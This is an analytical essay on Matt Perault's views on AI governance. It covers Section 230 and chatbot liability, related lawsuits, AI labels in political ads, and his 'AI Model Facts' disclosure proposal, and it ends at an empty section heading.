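# Matt Perault on what AI governance should take from social media platforms

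## Perault's career and how platforms came to govern themselves

Matt Perault is an American technology policy specialist and the head of artificial intelligence policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He worked on public policy at Facebook from 2011 to 2019 and then directed technology policy research centers at Duke University and the University of North Carolina (UNC). Since 2023 he has written regularly about how governments should treat AI companies, often drawing on what happened to social media. He has made his case across separate essays and interviews while holding different jobs.

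AI companies now face questions that online platforms faced first, such as who is liable when a customer uses the product to do harm and how much a company should have to publish about its own conduct. Perault has dealt with questions like these as a platform employee, an academic and an adviser to startup investors.

### Career

Perault grew up in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and holds a master's in public policy from Duke and a law degree from Harvard. Before joining Facebook, he was counsel to the Congressional Oversight Panel, which reviewed the 2008 US bank bailout. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, he managed policy strategy for Asia at Facebook in 2011 and became head of global policy development in 2013. His a16z profile lists competition, law enforcement and human rights among the issues he covered at Facebook.

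A technology company's policy department works out the company's position on laws and argues for it before governments. In a letter to a House subcommittee, Facebook (2019) said Perault worked on competition and economic policy and "routinely briefs regulators and members of Congress". He did not build products or run the teams that decided which posts stayed up. He told Brown Political Review's *BPR Interviews* that his "seminal issue" at the company was Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of US surveillance documents. Facebook first disputed press reports that the National Security Agency had direct access to its data. It then joined other companies in a coalition that lobbied for narrower surveillance, and Perault says that principles they helped draft ended up in a federal statute, the CLOUD Act.

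Perault moved to Duke in October 2019. He told Duke Today in *Tackling Technology's Unintended Consequences* (2019) that the politics around technology had made it hard to work with others on "smart regulation". In April 2022 he became director of a new Center on Technology Policy at UNC. UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet* (2022) lists the center's funders, including Meta (Facebook's parent company since 2021), Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and several foundations. News of his appointment at a16z came in November 2024, when ChainCatcher's *a16z appoints former Facebook policy director Matt Perault* (2024) relayed a report by The Information. By early February 2025 he was giving interviews in the new post.

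### How a large platform moderates content

"Trust and safety" refers to the people who deal with harmful or illegal behavior by a platform's users, along with their rules and tools. Part of their work is content moderation, which means deciding which posts to remove, restrict, label or leave up.

Content moderation starts with written rules. Company staff define what counts as a threat or hate speech, for example, and give examples of each. The platform then has to find posts that break the rules, through user reports or software. Thompson (2026), in *The Corporate Case for Platform Transparency*, gives the example of PhotoDNA, a tool for detecting images of child sexual abuse, and notes that automated systems often remove material before any user or human moderator has seen it. Human reviewers handle much of what remains. At Facebook, many of them work for outside contractors and follow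 guidance from the company. Users can appeal decisions they disagree with, and a few appeals go on to the Oversight Board, which Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Evelyn Douek* calls a "quasi-judicial entity".

Each stage produces mistakes, and better software would not fix all of them. Thompson describes a 2018 exercise in which trust and safety professionals applied the same guidelines to eight invented cases and did not all agree on any of them. Even a low error rate also produces many mistakes on a large platform. Facebook users upload more than 350 million photos a day, so a system that judged 99.9 percent of them correctly would still get 350,000 wrong each day.

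### What a transparency report contains

Platforms account for this work in regular transparency reports. Those from the early 2010s dealt mainly with user data and government requests for it. By 2018, after public alarm about election interference, Google, Facebook and Twitter were also publishing figures on the content they removed.

Thompson cites Meta figures showing that the company removed 21 million posts for nudity and sexual content in the second quarter of 2025, and that software detected 97 percent of them. Meta later restored 1.88 million posts, equal to about 9 percent of the removals. It restored 879,000 of those after users appealed and about a million without an appeal.

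These figures count what the company did. They don't measure how much forbidden material stayed up, though the percentages are easy to misread as if they did. Facebook has also said that software found 97 percent of the hate speech it removed before users reported it. Yet an internal study, among the documents that the former employee Frances Haugen copied in 2021, estimated that the company might act on as little as three to five percent of hate speech. The Conversationalist's *Blowing the Whistle on Facebook Is Just the First Step* quotes the estimate. Both figures can be true. If users write 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 40, 39 of which software found first, the published detection rate is above 97 percent, but 960 posts are still online.

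### Self-regulation in the 2010s

Platforms in the United States regulated themselves, writing and enforcing most of their rules without a legal duty to do so. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects an online service from liability for content that other people provide, and broadly protects its decisions to take content down. It does not protect the service from federal criminal law or from liability for content the service itself creates. The second exception matters a good deal for AI.

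Platforms improvised their rules over time. Danielle Citron, a law professor who advised several of the companies, told Dean Jackson in *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (2025) that Del Harvey, who was handling abuse at Twitter almost alone, asked her in 2009 for help explaining online stalking to the people in charge. Facebook had more detailed definitions of hate speech by then but kept them internal, and Citron remembers the public learning of them through a leak in 2011. She dates the turning point to 2014, when a harassment campaign targeted women in video gaming and celebrities' nude photographs were stolen. Advertisers objected to seeing their brands next to rape threats, and the companies then spent more on moderation and published fuller rules.

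Jeff Allen, a data scientist at Facebook from 2016 to 2019, gave Jackson a somewhat more favorable account. He said employees had often seen problems long before the press did, and used the bad publicity to get management's attention. After the Russian influence operation of 2016 and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Facebook told every product team to set up its own group to look for harm. In both accounts, the company acted because of outside pressure, which seldom came from the law.

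Two episodes from the end of the decade show how much discretion the companies had. In October 2019 Twitter announced a ban on paid political advertising. Yablon (2020) recounts in *Political Advertising, Digital Platforms, and the Deficiences of Self-Regulation* that Facebook did nearly the opposite, exempting politicians from its normal fact-checking. Google chose a third policy, so a candidate faced three sets of rules, none written by a legislature. The other episode is the creation of the Oversight Board. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced an independent appeals body in November 2018, after what Klonick describes as years of requests from the press, advocacy groups and users. But *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* points out that the Board's decisions bind Meta only as long as Meta agrees to be bound.

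### Perault on platforms before 2023

On July 16, 2019, while still at Facebook, Perault testified before the House antitrust subcommittee with witnesses from Google, Amazon and Apple. The chairman, David Cicilline, opened by accusing Congress and antitrust enforcers of letting these firms "regulate themselves with little oversight", according to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *Online Platforms and Market Power, Part 2* (2020).

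Perault's written statement, *Testimony of Matt Perault* (2019), is mostly about competition. He argued that Facebook had many rivals and that barriers to entry were low, since a new company could rent computing power and reach users through app stores. He presented Facebook's size as an advantage for safety, because the company could dedicate 30,000 people to protecting its users. He also said that companies should not be the only ones making the rules and that Facebook would welcome "an updated regulatory framework". He was presenting Facebook's position as its employee, but he repeated the point about size after he left. In the interview with Brown Political Review, he argued that large companies can probably deal with privacy, harmful content and election security better than small ones, and that breaking them up might not give people better products.

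His first proposals as an academic were addressed to the companies. With Daniel Kreiss, a communication scholar at UNC, he criticized Twitter's ban in *Four Ways to Fix Social Media's Political Ads Problem*, a New York Times op-ed (2019). A ban, they wrote, would hurt challengers and little-known candidates, who rely on cheap digital advertising, and would leave incumbents with their large free audiences. They asked platforms to do four things instead:

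- stop accepting political advertisers' own target lists unseen, or accept only lists of a kind the platform could verify, such as the registered voters of one party in a district
- limit the categories by which political advertisers can target people
- let a verified rival campaign send a reply to the same audience that saw an ad
- give the revenue from political ads to work on election integrity, or spend it on their own

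The four suggestions are concrete and show knowledge of the ad system, which Kreiss and Perault credit to Perault's time at Facebook. All four depend on the company's consent.

Within a year, Perault was asking more of government. His *Section 230* (2020), a set of proposals for the next administration, called for new federal criminal law against voter suppression and incitement to riot, and for a requirement that platforms obey court orders to remove illegal content. *Section 230 Reform* (2021), published in May, is the fullest statement of his early position. It argues that most plans to weaken Section 230 would strengthen the large platforms they were aimed at.

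The argument rests on the cost of lawsuits. A platform can now use Section 230 to have a case dismissed before discovery, the expensive stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Some reformers would protect only platforms that behave reasonably. A court would then have to examine whether the platform had been reasonable, which would make an early dismissal much harder to get. Perault expected platforms to respond by removing more speech or making it harder to post. A company like Facebook could also absorb the expense, but its smaller competitors could not.

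He extended this to procedural duties, in the part of the paper that bears most directly on his later writing about AI. Bills in Congress and the draft Digital Services Act in the European Union would have required platforms to run reporting channels and appeals and to publish transparency reports. The largest companies already did most of this. For a small platform, Perault wrote, many of the requirements were "prohibitively burdensome" because they would move staff from engineering and sales into compliance. He noted that Facebook had more than 50,000 employees, while Reddit had roughly 700, and that Zuckerberg had endorsed such reforms.

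The mechanism is plausible, but the paper offers little measurement to support it. Perault doesn't estimate what an appeals system or a transparency report costs a company of Reddit's size. His main historical example is SESTA/FOSTA, a 2018 law against online sex trafficking that removed part of the Section 230 protection. Smaller dating sites closed, and Facebook entered the dating market soon afterward. That sequence fits his theory but doesn't show that the law helped Facebook. His two uses of company size also conflict somewhat. If safety work takes thousands of people, exempting small platforms from it may protect competition but leave their users less safe.

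Perault wanted the state to take on part of the job of policing election speech. He thought it odd to expect companies to do this when governments already regulate elections. If voter suppression were a federal crime, prosecutors could charge people who spread false voting information, platforms would have a legal basis for handing over evidence, and Section 230 would be no defense. He also wrote that existing transparency reports lacked the detailed data researchers needed to see where moderation was failing, and he proposed legal protection for researchers and platforms that shared such data safely.

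In April 2022 Perault and J. Scott Babwah Brennen turned the approach into a guide for state lawmakers. Its 13 recommendations covered understanding moderation, enforcing the law against harmful content, and investing in local news and media literacy. Axios' *States' next tech target* (2022) reported on the guide and the center's corporate funding, and Perault replied that "funding doesn't buy output".

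### What a policy insider can know

Perault's eight years in a policy department make him a good source on how a company forms a position and how a proposed duty turns into work for lawyers and engineers, but that company was very large. In the Technology Policy Institute's February 2025 interview, *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, he recalled that Facebook had perhaps 1,500 or 2,000 employees when he joined and a policy team of hundreds by the time he left. The cost of regulation to startups was a theme of his academic work, but he said it had been "always a theory that we had". He came to know startups closely only at a16z.

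The experience is a much weaker guide to whether any of the rules reduced harm. Policy staff do not observe that directly, and companies rarely publish what their own researchers find. Haugen's documents were an exception, but Perault had misgivings about how they came out. In a November 2021 essay for ProMarket, he warned that companies would become less willing to hire people who might leak, though such people often bring valuable new perspectives. The concern is reasonable, but outsiders learned of the estimate of three to five percent from that leak, and no transparency report had included it.

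Legal duties do not necessarily fill the gap. Tech Policy Press' *Is Trust & Safety Dead or Just Evolving* quotes Citron and her fellow law professor Ari Waldman, who worry that harms may persist under laws such as the Digital Services Act if companies "replace action with paperwork". In 2021 Perault had proposed a remedy he called "regulatory curiosity", in which lawmakers would try a rule for a fixed period, collect data on its effects and then revise it. Four years later he told the Technology Policy Institute that legislators showed little interest in this, probably because the political rewards come when a bill passes. He named Utah's program for testing AI products under relaxed rules as a promising experiment, but said he did not think it had a formal process for measuring its effects.

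## 2023: whether AI companies should have the legal shield that platforms had

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Perault, then at UNC, published the essay *Section 230 Won’t Protect ChatGPT* on the legal website Lawfare. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Perault (2023) predicted that courts would not extend the platforms' legal shield to most of what such models produce, so AI companies would face the liability that critics had long wanted to impose on social media. He thought this was the most likely reading of the law but a poor outcome, and he suggested that Congress give the companies a limited and temporary shield.

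### The test and the words "in part"

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Perault sets out three questions that a judge asks when a company invokes it:

1. Does the defendant provide or use an interactive computer service, such as a website that many people can reach?
2. Is the plaintiff trying to hold the defendant liable as a publisher or speaker?
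3. Did another information content provider supply the content behind the claim?

A company loses the defense if the answer to any one of these questions is "no." The third question is the difficult one for a chatbot. Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Two parties can therefore both be providers of the same sentence, and a company that helped write it can lose protection even if a user wrote most of it.

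Perault found it hard to imagine a court ruling that a model had played no part in developing a text it drafted on request. He pointed out that Twitter does not draft its users' tweets and that most Google results only identify existing pages. But he thought a company might keep the legal shield if it used a language model only to rank search results or highlight passages in them.

Dana Reed, a hypothetical dentist, has never been in trouble with the law, so the sentence "Dana Reed went to prison for insurance fraud" is false.

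- As a user's post: someone writes the sentence on Facebook. Facebook runs an interactive computer service, Reed's suit would treat it as the publisher, and the user supplied the words. All three answers are yes, so Reed can sue the user but not Facebook.
- As a search snippet: someone has put the sentence on a website, and Google's software displays it under a link to the page. The words still come from somebody else, so Google has the same defense.
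- As a chatbot's answer: someone asks who Dana Reed is, and the model generates the sentence, which nobody had written before. The first two answers are still yes. But the user supplied only a question, and on Perault's reading the company is at least partly responsible for the answer and loses the defense.

To win the third case, Reed would still have to prove defamation, including that the company was at fault. Section 230 determines whether a company can get a suit dismissed without arguing those points.

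### What he expected from full liability

Perault granted that liability would do some good. A language model could give bomb-making instructions or help a disinformation campaign, and a company that might have to pay for harmful output has a reason to design a model that produces less of it.

However, Perault expected exposure to lawsuits to have large drawbacks. Companies would release models only where they could afford the lawsuits, so they might leave them out of some products, restrict what they could do, or admit only vetted users. They would also suppress lawful speech, because a company that cannot tell which answer will bring a suit has reason to avoid the whole subject. Differences between state laws might force them to change a product from state to state or withdraw it from some. Google and Microsoft could afford the legal bills more easily than a startup could.

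The last point repeats his 2021 argument about Reddit and Facebook, again without figures. Their absence is more excusable here because the market hardly existed, and he asked academics to measure what would be lost if Congress did nothing. A weakness in the comparison is that platforms need protection largely because they can't check what millions of strangers write. An AI company trains the model and sets its rules, so it has more control over the output than Facebook has over a post, even if it can't foresee every answer.

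### The reforms he considered

Perault did not want total immunity. He wrote that the aim should be to make companies bear costs in line with the social harm their products cause. A company that bears none of those costs has less reason to prevent illegal output. He evaluated three changes to the law against that aim.

Congress could delete "or in part" from the definition, so that only someone responsible for an entire text would count as its provider. A chatbot company could then point to the user's prompt and keep the shield. But every other online service that was partly responsible for unlawful content could keep it too, and Perault thought most policymakers wanted the opposite.

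Congress could instead keep the existing definition and add that a language model is not a content provider when it generates text in answer to someone else's query. That would leave the law unchanged for everyone else, but Perault judged it too generous to AI companies. He noted that either change might attract more votes as part of a package, for example with a change that let people sue platforms under state civil rights law.

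Perault tentatively favored a separate statute giving language models a narrow immunity that would expire after two years. Companies would remain liable in some cases, such as active involvement in federal crimes. The law would allow them to give data to researchers and would protect both sides when they shared it safely. Publicly funded audit committees of technologists, academics and community organizations would study the models' effects, including whether they harmed marginalized groups or censored particular political views. The committees might have to recommend a permanent policy at the end. The proposal applies the idea of "regulatory curiosity" from his 2021 paper.

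Perault's plan is more careful than a blanket exemption, but it does not settle which lawsuits could go ahead. The only exception he names, for federal crimes, is already in Section 230, so it does not make the new immunity any narrower than the old one. He does not say whether Dana Reed could sue during the two years. The immunity would also stop many cases before discovery, and the data sharing meant to produce evidence instead seems to be voluntary, so a company could withhold embarrassing data.

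### The case that Section 230 does cover chatbots

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, answered Perault in the Techdirt article *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She shared his fear of what lawsuits would do, quoting him on it at length, but thought he had misread the law. The two also debated the question on Lawfare's podcast.

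Miers started from a rule that Perault's essay does not discuss. In a case about Roommates.com, a site for finding housemates, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a service becomes a co-developer of content only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site lost protection for menus that steered users into stating allegedly discriminatory preferences, but kept it for a blank box where they could write whatever they liked. Miers compared ChatGPT to the blank box because it produces nothing until a user types something and OpenAI does not encourage unlawful requests. She also relied on *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, in which another appeals court protected Google's automatic search snippets because the text came from other people's websites. She argued that ChatGPT's answers likewise consist of other people's text, rearranged by an algorithm.

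Bambauer and Surdeanu (2023), in *Authorbots*, reached a more divided conclusion. Derek Bambauer is a law professor and Mihai Surdeanu a computer scientist, both then at the University of Arizona. They distinguished four situations:

- The model makes up a claim that has no basis in its training data. The company is probably a content provider and has no shield.
- The model restates a claim from its training data in other words. The shield probably applies, because courts have usually treated summarizing as a publisher's work.
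- The model repeats a claim almost word for word. The case for protection is stronger still.
- A leading question draws out a defamatory answer that a neutral question would not have produced. They found no similar precedent, but thought a court might treat the chatbot as a neutral tool and hold only the user responsible.

The wording of the statute favors Perault's position when the model invents the accusation. Section 230 requires that "another" provider supplied the information, and in Reed's case nobody else did. This is true even though every word in the answer appeared somewhere in the training data. As Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* notes, citing the law professor Eugene Volokh, people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and they are still liable for libel. In a comment under her article, Miers conceded to a reader that the remixing argument was not the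 strongest, and said she put more weight on the user as the source of the content. That argument works if the user types "write an article saying that Dana Reed went to prison for fraud", but not if the user asks who Reed is.

Perault's reading goes too far in the other direction by denying protection to some accurate summaries. If a newspaper libels Reed and a chatbot accurately paraphrases the article, he would normally treat the company as a provider because its model drafted the text. But the newspaper supplied the falsehood, so the material contribution rule points toward protection. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh's blog, accurate summaries of this kind may be immune, while new claims are not. That distinction fits the statute's text and the precedents better than protecting all chatbot output or none of it.

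It would be awkward to apply because, as Bambauer and Surdeanu point out, ChatGPT kept no record of where its answers came from. It would be easier to apply to chatbots that link to their sources. Techdirt's *liability* page describes a 2026 case in which Google's AI summaries falsely tied two Munich publishers to scams. Munich's regional court found that the linked sources did not contain the connection, and treated the summary as Google's own words. The court applied German law, but the facts are close to Reed's.

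The two Arizona scholars also thought that liability for invented claims would deter nothing, because any program that makes errors will eventually defame somebody. That seems too hasty, since the prospect of damages gives a company a reason to lower its error rate even if it can't eliminate errors. The scholars added that the danger was small because few people took ChatGPT's answers seriously at the time, but this is hard to defend given the lawsuits that followed.

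### What the courts have done

The Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* the day before Perault's essay appeared. The family of a woman killed in a terrorist attack argued that YouTube lost its Section 230 protection when its algorithm recommended Islamic State videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI generates poetry and polemics, and that such content "is not protected". Perault thought a win for the family would open the way to liability for algorithms generally. In May 2023 the justices resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. On the same day they ruled unanimously for Twitter in the related case of *Taamneh*, finding that it had not aided the terrorists. Gorsuch's remark therefore has no legal force, although the two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 share his view. eDiscovery Today's *Will Section 230 Protect ChatGPT & Other AI Chatbots from Liability* (2023) reports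 that one of them, former congressman Chris Cox, said the law would be no defense for content that ChatGPT creates.

More than three years later, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described whether Section 230 protects generative AI output as a question courts had yet to settle. The closest test so far concerns advertising. In March 2026, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on the same day in two suits against Meta over investment scams on Facebook, which Goldman (2026) compares in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In *Bouck*, the victims said that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, and Seeborg refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs said only that Meta's algorithm had spread ads that the scammers wrote, and he dismissed the case under Section 230.

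The two cases divide almost exactly where Perault had drawn the line between drafting content and distributing it. But *Bouck* is weak precedent. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter stress that Seeborg took the allegations as true and made no findings of fact. The victims also gained little from the ruling. In June, Seeborg dismissed their suit under a federal securities statute, reasoning that if Meta had helped write the false ads, the victims were really making a securities claim, which they could not bring under state law.

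The best-known defamation case ended without a ruling on Section 230. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia after ChatGPT generated a fictitious legal complaint about him. According to Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI argued that the user knew the text was false and that its terms warned of such errors. The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), she found that no reasonable person would have taken the output as fact given the warnings, and that OpenAI's extensive work to reduce invented answers showed it had not been negligent. A company can evidently still win without Section 230, but here it took well over a year of further litigation, which is the expense Perault was worried about.

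Most of the serious cases concern physical harm, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have argued them differently. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself sued the maker of the companion chatbot he had used. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case in 2025, finding it plausible that the company owed users a duty of care. The parents of Adam Raine, who also died by suicide, argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the allegations, which include reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs,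 filed three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expects them to be added to the coordinated cases.

A defective design claim can get past Section 230 at the second question, before a court asks who wrote the words, because the plaintiff is suing the company as a manufacturer, not as a publisher. Quinn Emanuel found that courts had often dealt with chatbot cases this way without discussing Section 230. OpenAI has other defenses. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. The plaintiff in another suit over the shooting is contesting OpenAI's claim to First Amendment protection.

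Lawsuits over image generators may produce a more direct ruling. Three teenagers in Tennessee allege that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identifies the case as a possible test of Section 230. It would challenge Miers's best argument because the model made the images, even though a user asked for them.

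The shield has meanwhile become less valuable. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defense. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticizes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* because services may now have to go through long and costly litigation before they can appeal. Judges can still dismiss a case at the start. But Perault's case for immunity depended on reliably ending weak suits early, and a statute modeled on Section 230 would now do so less reliably in the courts that matter most to AI companies.

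### Congress and Perault's predictions

Perault wrote that none of his reforms was likely to pass. He expected Congress to hold hearings and draft bills meant for headlines, while courts set the rules. His prediction has proved right. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to deny generative AI any Section 230 protection, a plan that Reason's *A.I. Needs Section 230 To Flourish* attacked as a threat to the technology. A later bipartisan bill would repeal Section 230 altogether after a set period. Marcus supported that bill in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, but knew of no vote on it. In March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing for the law's thirtieth anniversary, where Carson (2026) asked in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* whether Congress would repeat the mistakes of Section 230 with AI.

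Perault's legal forecast has been broadly right so far, though no binding decision about a chatbot has yet confirmed it. Carozza and Nossel, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025) that legal experts largely agree with it. Perault did not anticipate that product design would become the main basis for legal challenges. Miers anticipated this at least in outline, listing design claims among the developments that could get around Section 230.

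Perault's forecast that companies would "dramatically" narrow the release of their models has so far been his least accurate. OpenAI's products are available in more than 150 countries, according to Carozza and Nossel, and its published content guidelines were little more than 1,000 words long in late 2025. Some of the loss he predicted may still be real, because nobody can observe the features that companies left out for fear of lawsuits. The evidence is better for the benefit he conceded. OpenAI and Character.AI both told Fortune (2025) that they had added parental controls in response to suits over teenagers' suicides, while denying the claims.

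Perault was partly right about differing state rules. Minnesota has banned services from letting users create fake nude images of real people, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, reports that a federal judge refused in September to suspend the law while xAI challenges it. xAI must therefore meet a requirement in Minnesota that goes well beyond federal law. But that requirement comes from a new statute aimed at one harm, not from the general exposure to lawsuits that he had in mind.

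## 2023 to 2026: ad labels, transparency reports and AI Model Facts

In 2025, after joining a16z, Perault argued that the law should require AI companies to publish only a few plain facts about each model, and that anything more should be voluntary. In his earlier work at UNC on disclosure in political advertising, he doubted that labels would help voters but wanted researchers to have much more data.

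### Labels on political ads

In December 2023 the UNC center released *The new political ad machine*, by J. Scott Babwah Brennen and Perault. It covers four common fears about generative AI in campaign ads: that it would make deceptive ads cheaper and therefore more common, make them look more realistic, help campaigns tailor them to small groups of voters, and reproduce racial, gender or national bias.

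Brennen and Perault thought the research supported the concern about bias. They were less worried about mass persuasion, because studies had found little sign that political ads or single pieces of online misinformation change many minds. Ads seem to do more for turnout and fundraising. Brennen and Perault saw a greater danger in small local races, where voters hardly know the candidates and few reporters cover the race.

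Lawmakers had mostly proposed watermarks on AI content, disclaimers on ads that use it, and bans on deceptive uses. Based on studies of older political disclaimers, Brennen and Perault doubted that watermarks or disclaimers would have much effect. In *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Perault and Brennen (2023) argued that it makes little difference whether a deceptive image came from an AI model or from Photoshop, and that the law should address the harm to the election.

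Five of their ten recommendations do that. These call for laws against voter suppression, funding to enforce civil rights law, large amounts of accurate information in local races, digital literacy programs, and guidance from the Federal Election Commission on bias in ads. The other five would produce evidence through studies of AI ads and possible remedies, policy experiments, research on liability, public archives of political ads in all media, and reports on what campaigns' vendors spend. Pluribus News singled out the idea that campaigns should submit copies of their ads with their finance reports.

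### What later studies found

Brennen moved to New York University (NYU) and tested labels there in 2024 with three colleagues. The sample was more than 1,000 people, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Brennen described the design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Each participant saw two ads for invented county commission candidates, who appeared to be Republicans, Democrats or neither. Each ad carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or none. Michigan's label says the video has been "manipulated" by technical means and shows events that did not occur. Florida's says generative AI helped create the video. Participants rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ads' accuracy, and said whether they would share, like or flag the ads.

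The labels only slightly hurt candidates who used AI, partly because many viewers didn't notice the labels. They lowered participants' ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party. Participants already rated the other party's candidates so low that a label made no difference. In attack ads, the label lowered ratings of the attacker but didn't help the person attacked.

The result mostly supports the doubts raised in 2023. A legislature might welcome a penalty for candidates who deceive voters, but Slashdot quotes the researchers as finding the same pattern for harmless uses of AI. A candidate who labels a computer-generated background is therefore penalized, while a dishonest rival can avoid the penalty by leaving the label off. Participants wanted labels on every use of AI. The rule they liked least was the one most of these states had chosen, which requires labels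 only on deceptive uses.

Political consultants, who have an interest in avoiding labels, reached a similar result. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a test in which their trade association's foundation made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without AI. A generic AI disclaimer made viewers trust the message less even when the ad contained no AI. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, and many viewers missed the ones in small type.

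A label can damage the candidate without making the message less convincing. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They randomly varied what they told people about who wrote it. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive, though a label might have more effect on a forged video than on these policy arguments.

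Nobody knows how common AI-made political ads were in 2024. For *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) tried to collect every AI-made political message they could, with help from the consultants' association and the public, and found 71. Some were already famous, such as a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, but others came from county and state campaigns. Three other trackers each had fewer than 100.

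The low total reflects the limits of the search as much as the use of AI in the election. Consultants submitted very few examples. Meta and Google labeled AI use in political ads but left the label out of the data that researchers can download, so research assistants had to check each ad for a small gray line of text. One extra column in Meta's spreadsheet would have let them filter for labeled ads. The count is also a poor guide to later elections, since Glueck, in *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, describes AI campaign ads as a fast-moving field.

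### AI Model Facts

Many AI developers already publish system cards, which describe how a model works and how they trained it. Lawmakers have proposed requiring much more, including impact assessments, details of training data, energy use and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In *AI Model Facts*, a 2025 post for a16z, Perault argued that many of these duties would do little for users and would fall hardest on "Little Tech," the firm's name for startups. He repeated his 2021 argument about compliance costs and added that if the law punishes errors in a disclosure, a company has to pay people to check every item. He wanted a mandate only where the public benefit clearly outweighs the cost to startups, but again gave no estimate of that cost.

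His alternative is a short fact sheet. The right-hand column below fills it in for Heron 2, an invented chatbot model.

| Item | Perault's reason for including it | Entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cutoff date | Users can tell which events are too recent for the model to know about | March 2026 |
| Release date | Users can tell whether they have the developer's latest model, and whether a rival's is newer | September 14, 2026 |
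| Supported languages | Users can see which languages are likely to get the most accurate answers | English, Spanish, Portuguese |
| Company headquarters | Some people prefer a model from a particular country | Denver, United States |
| Links to the terms of service and, where relevant, content standards and privacy policy | Users can better understand how the product works | Three links |
| Scores on standard benchmarks | Users can compare performance, if the tests are well established and easy for a startup to run | 71 percent on a common coding test |

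Perault was tentative about the last item, calling it a "conceivable" requirement. He compared the sheet to the basic information that people provide when they register a domain name. The law might set some presentation guidelines so that users can compare models, but companies would keep some freedom over the format.

Developers of base models, the models that others adapt, would have to publish a sheet with every new model and correct it when they learned that something material had changed or was wrong. A startup that fine-tunes an open model, or trains it further for its own purposes, would be exempt. Perault argued that such a startup cannot reliably state how someone else trained the original, so a mandate would produce inaccurate sheets.

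That reason justifies only part of the exemption. Of the six items, only the cutoff date depends much on the original training. A startup knows its own release date, address and terms of service, and it can run benchmarks on its own version. Perault partly conceded this when he wrote that any duties for such firms should be limited to facts they know, such as their location or their own model's scores.

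The AI Model Facts sheet would help someone choose a chatbot, but it would be of little use to a researcher studying the harm chatbots do. In 2023 Perault wanted ad archives for researchers, as well as audit committees to study language models, but the sheet has no equivalent of either.

### The two Bonta cases

Perault also argued that many of the broader mandates are unconstitutional. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts give states more room to require commercial disclosures if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not "unduly burdensome" to provide. He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions against California, both named after its attorney general, Rob Bonta.

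*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that made online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The court blocked that duty before trial, calling it "highly subjective" and "onerous." It applied the First Amendment even to reports that only the government would see. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law requiring social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderate content. The court found that the law would force a company to express views on politically charged subjects and went further than it needed to inform consumers.

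Perault concluded that a law requiring AI developers to predict safety risks or assess bias would fail for the same reasons. His argument is strong against a duty to speculate, but weaker against a duty to report past events, such as whether a company ran a particular test or how often its filter failed. Those are facts, though a company can still object to the state's choice of categories, as X did.

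### Two lessons from platform reports

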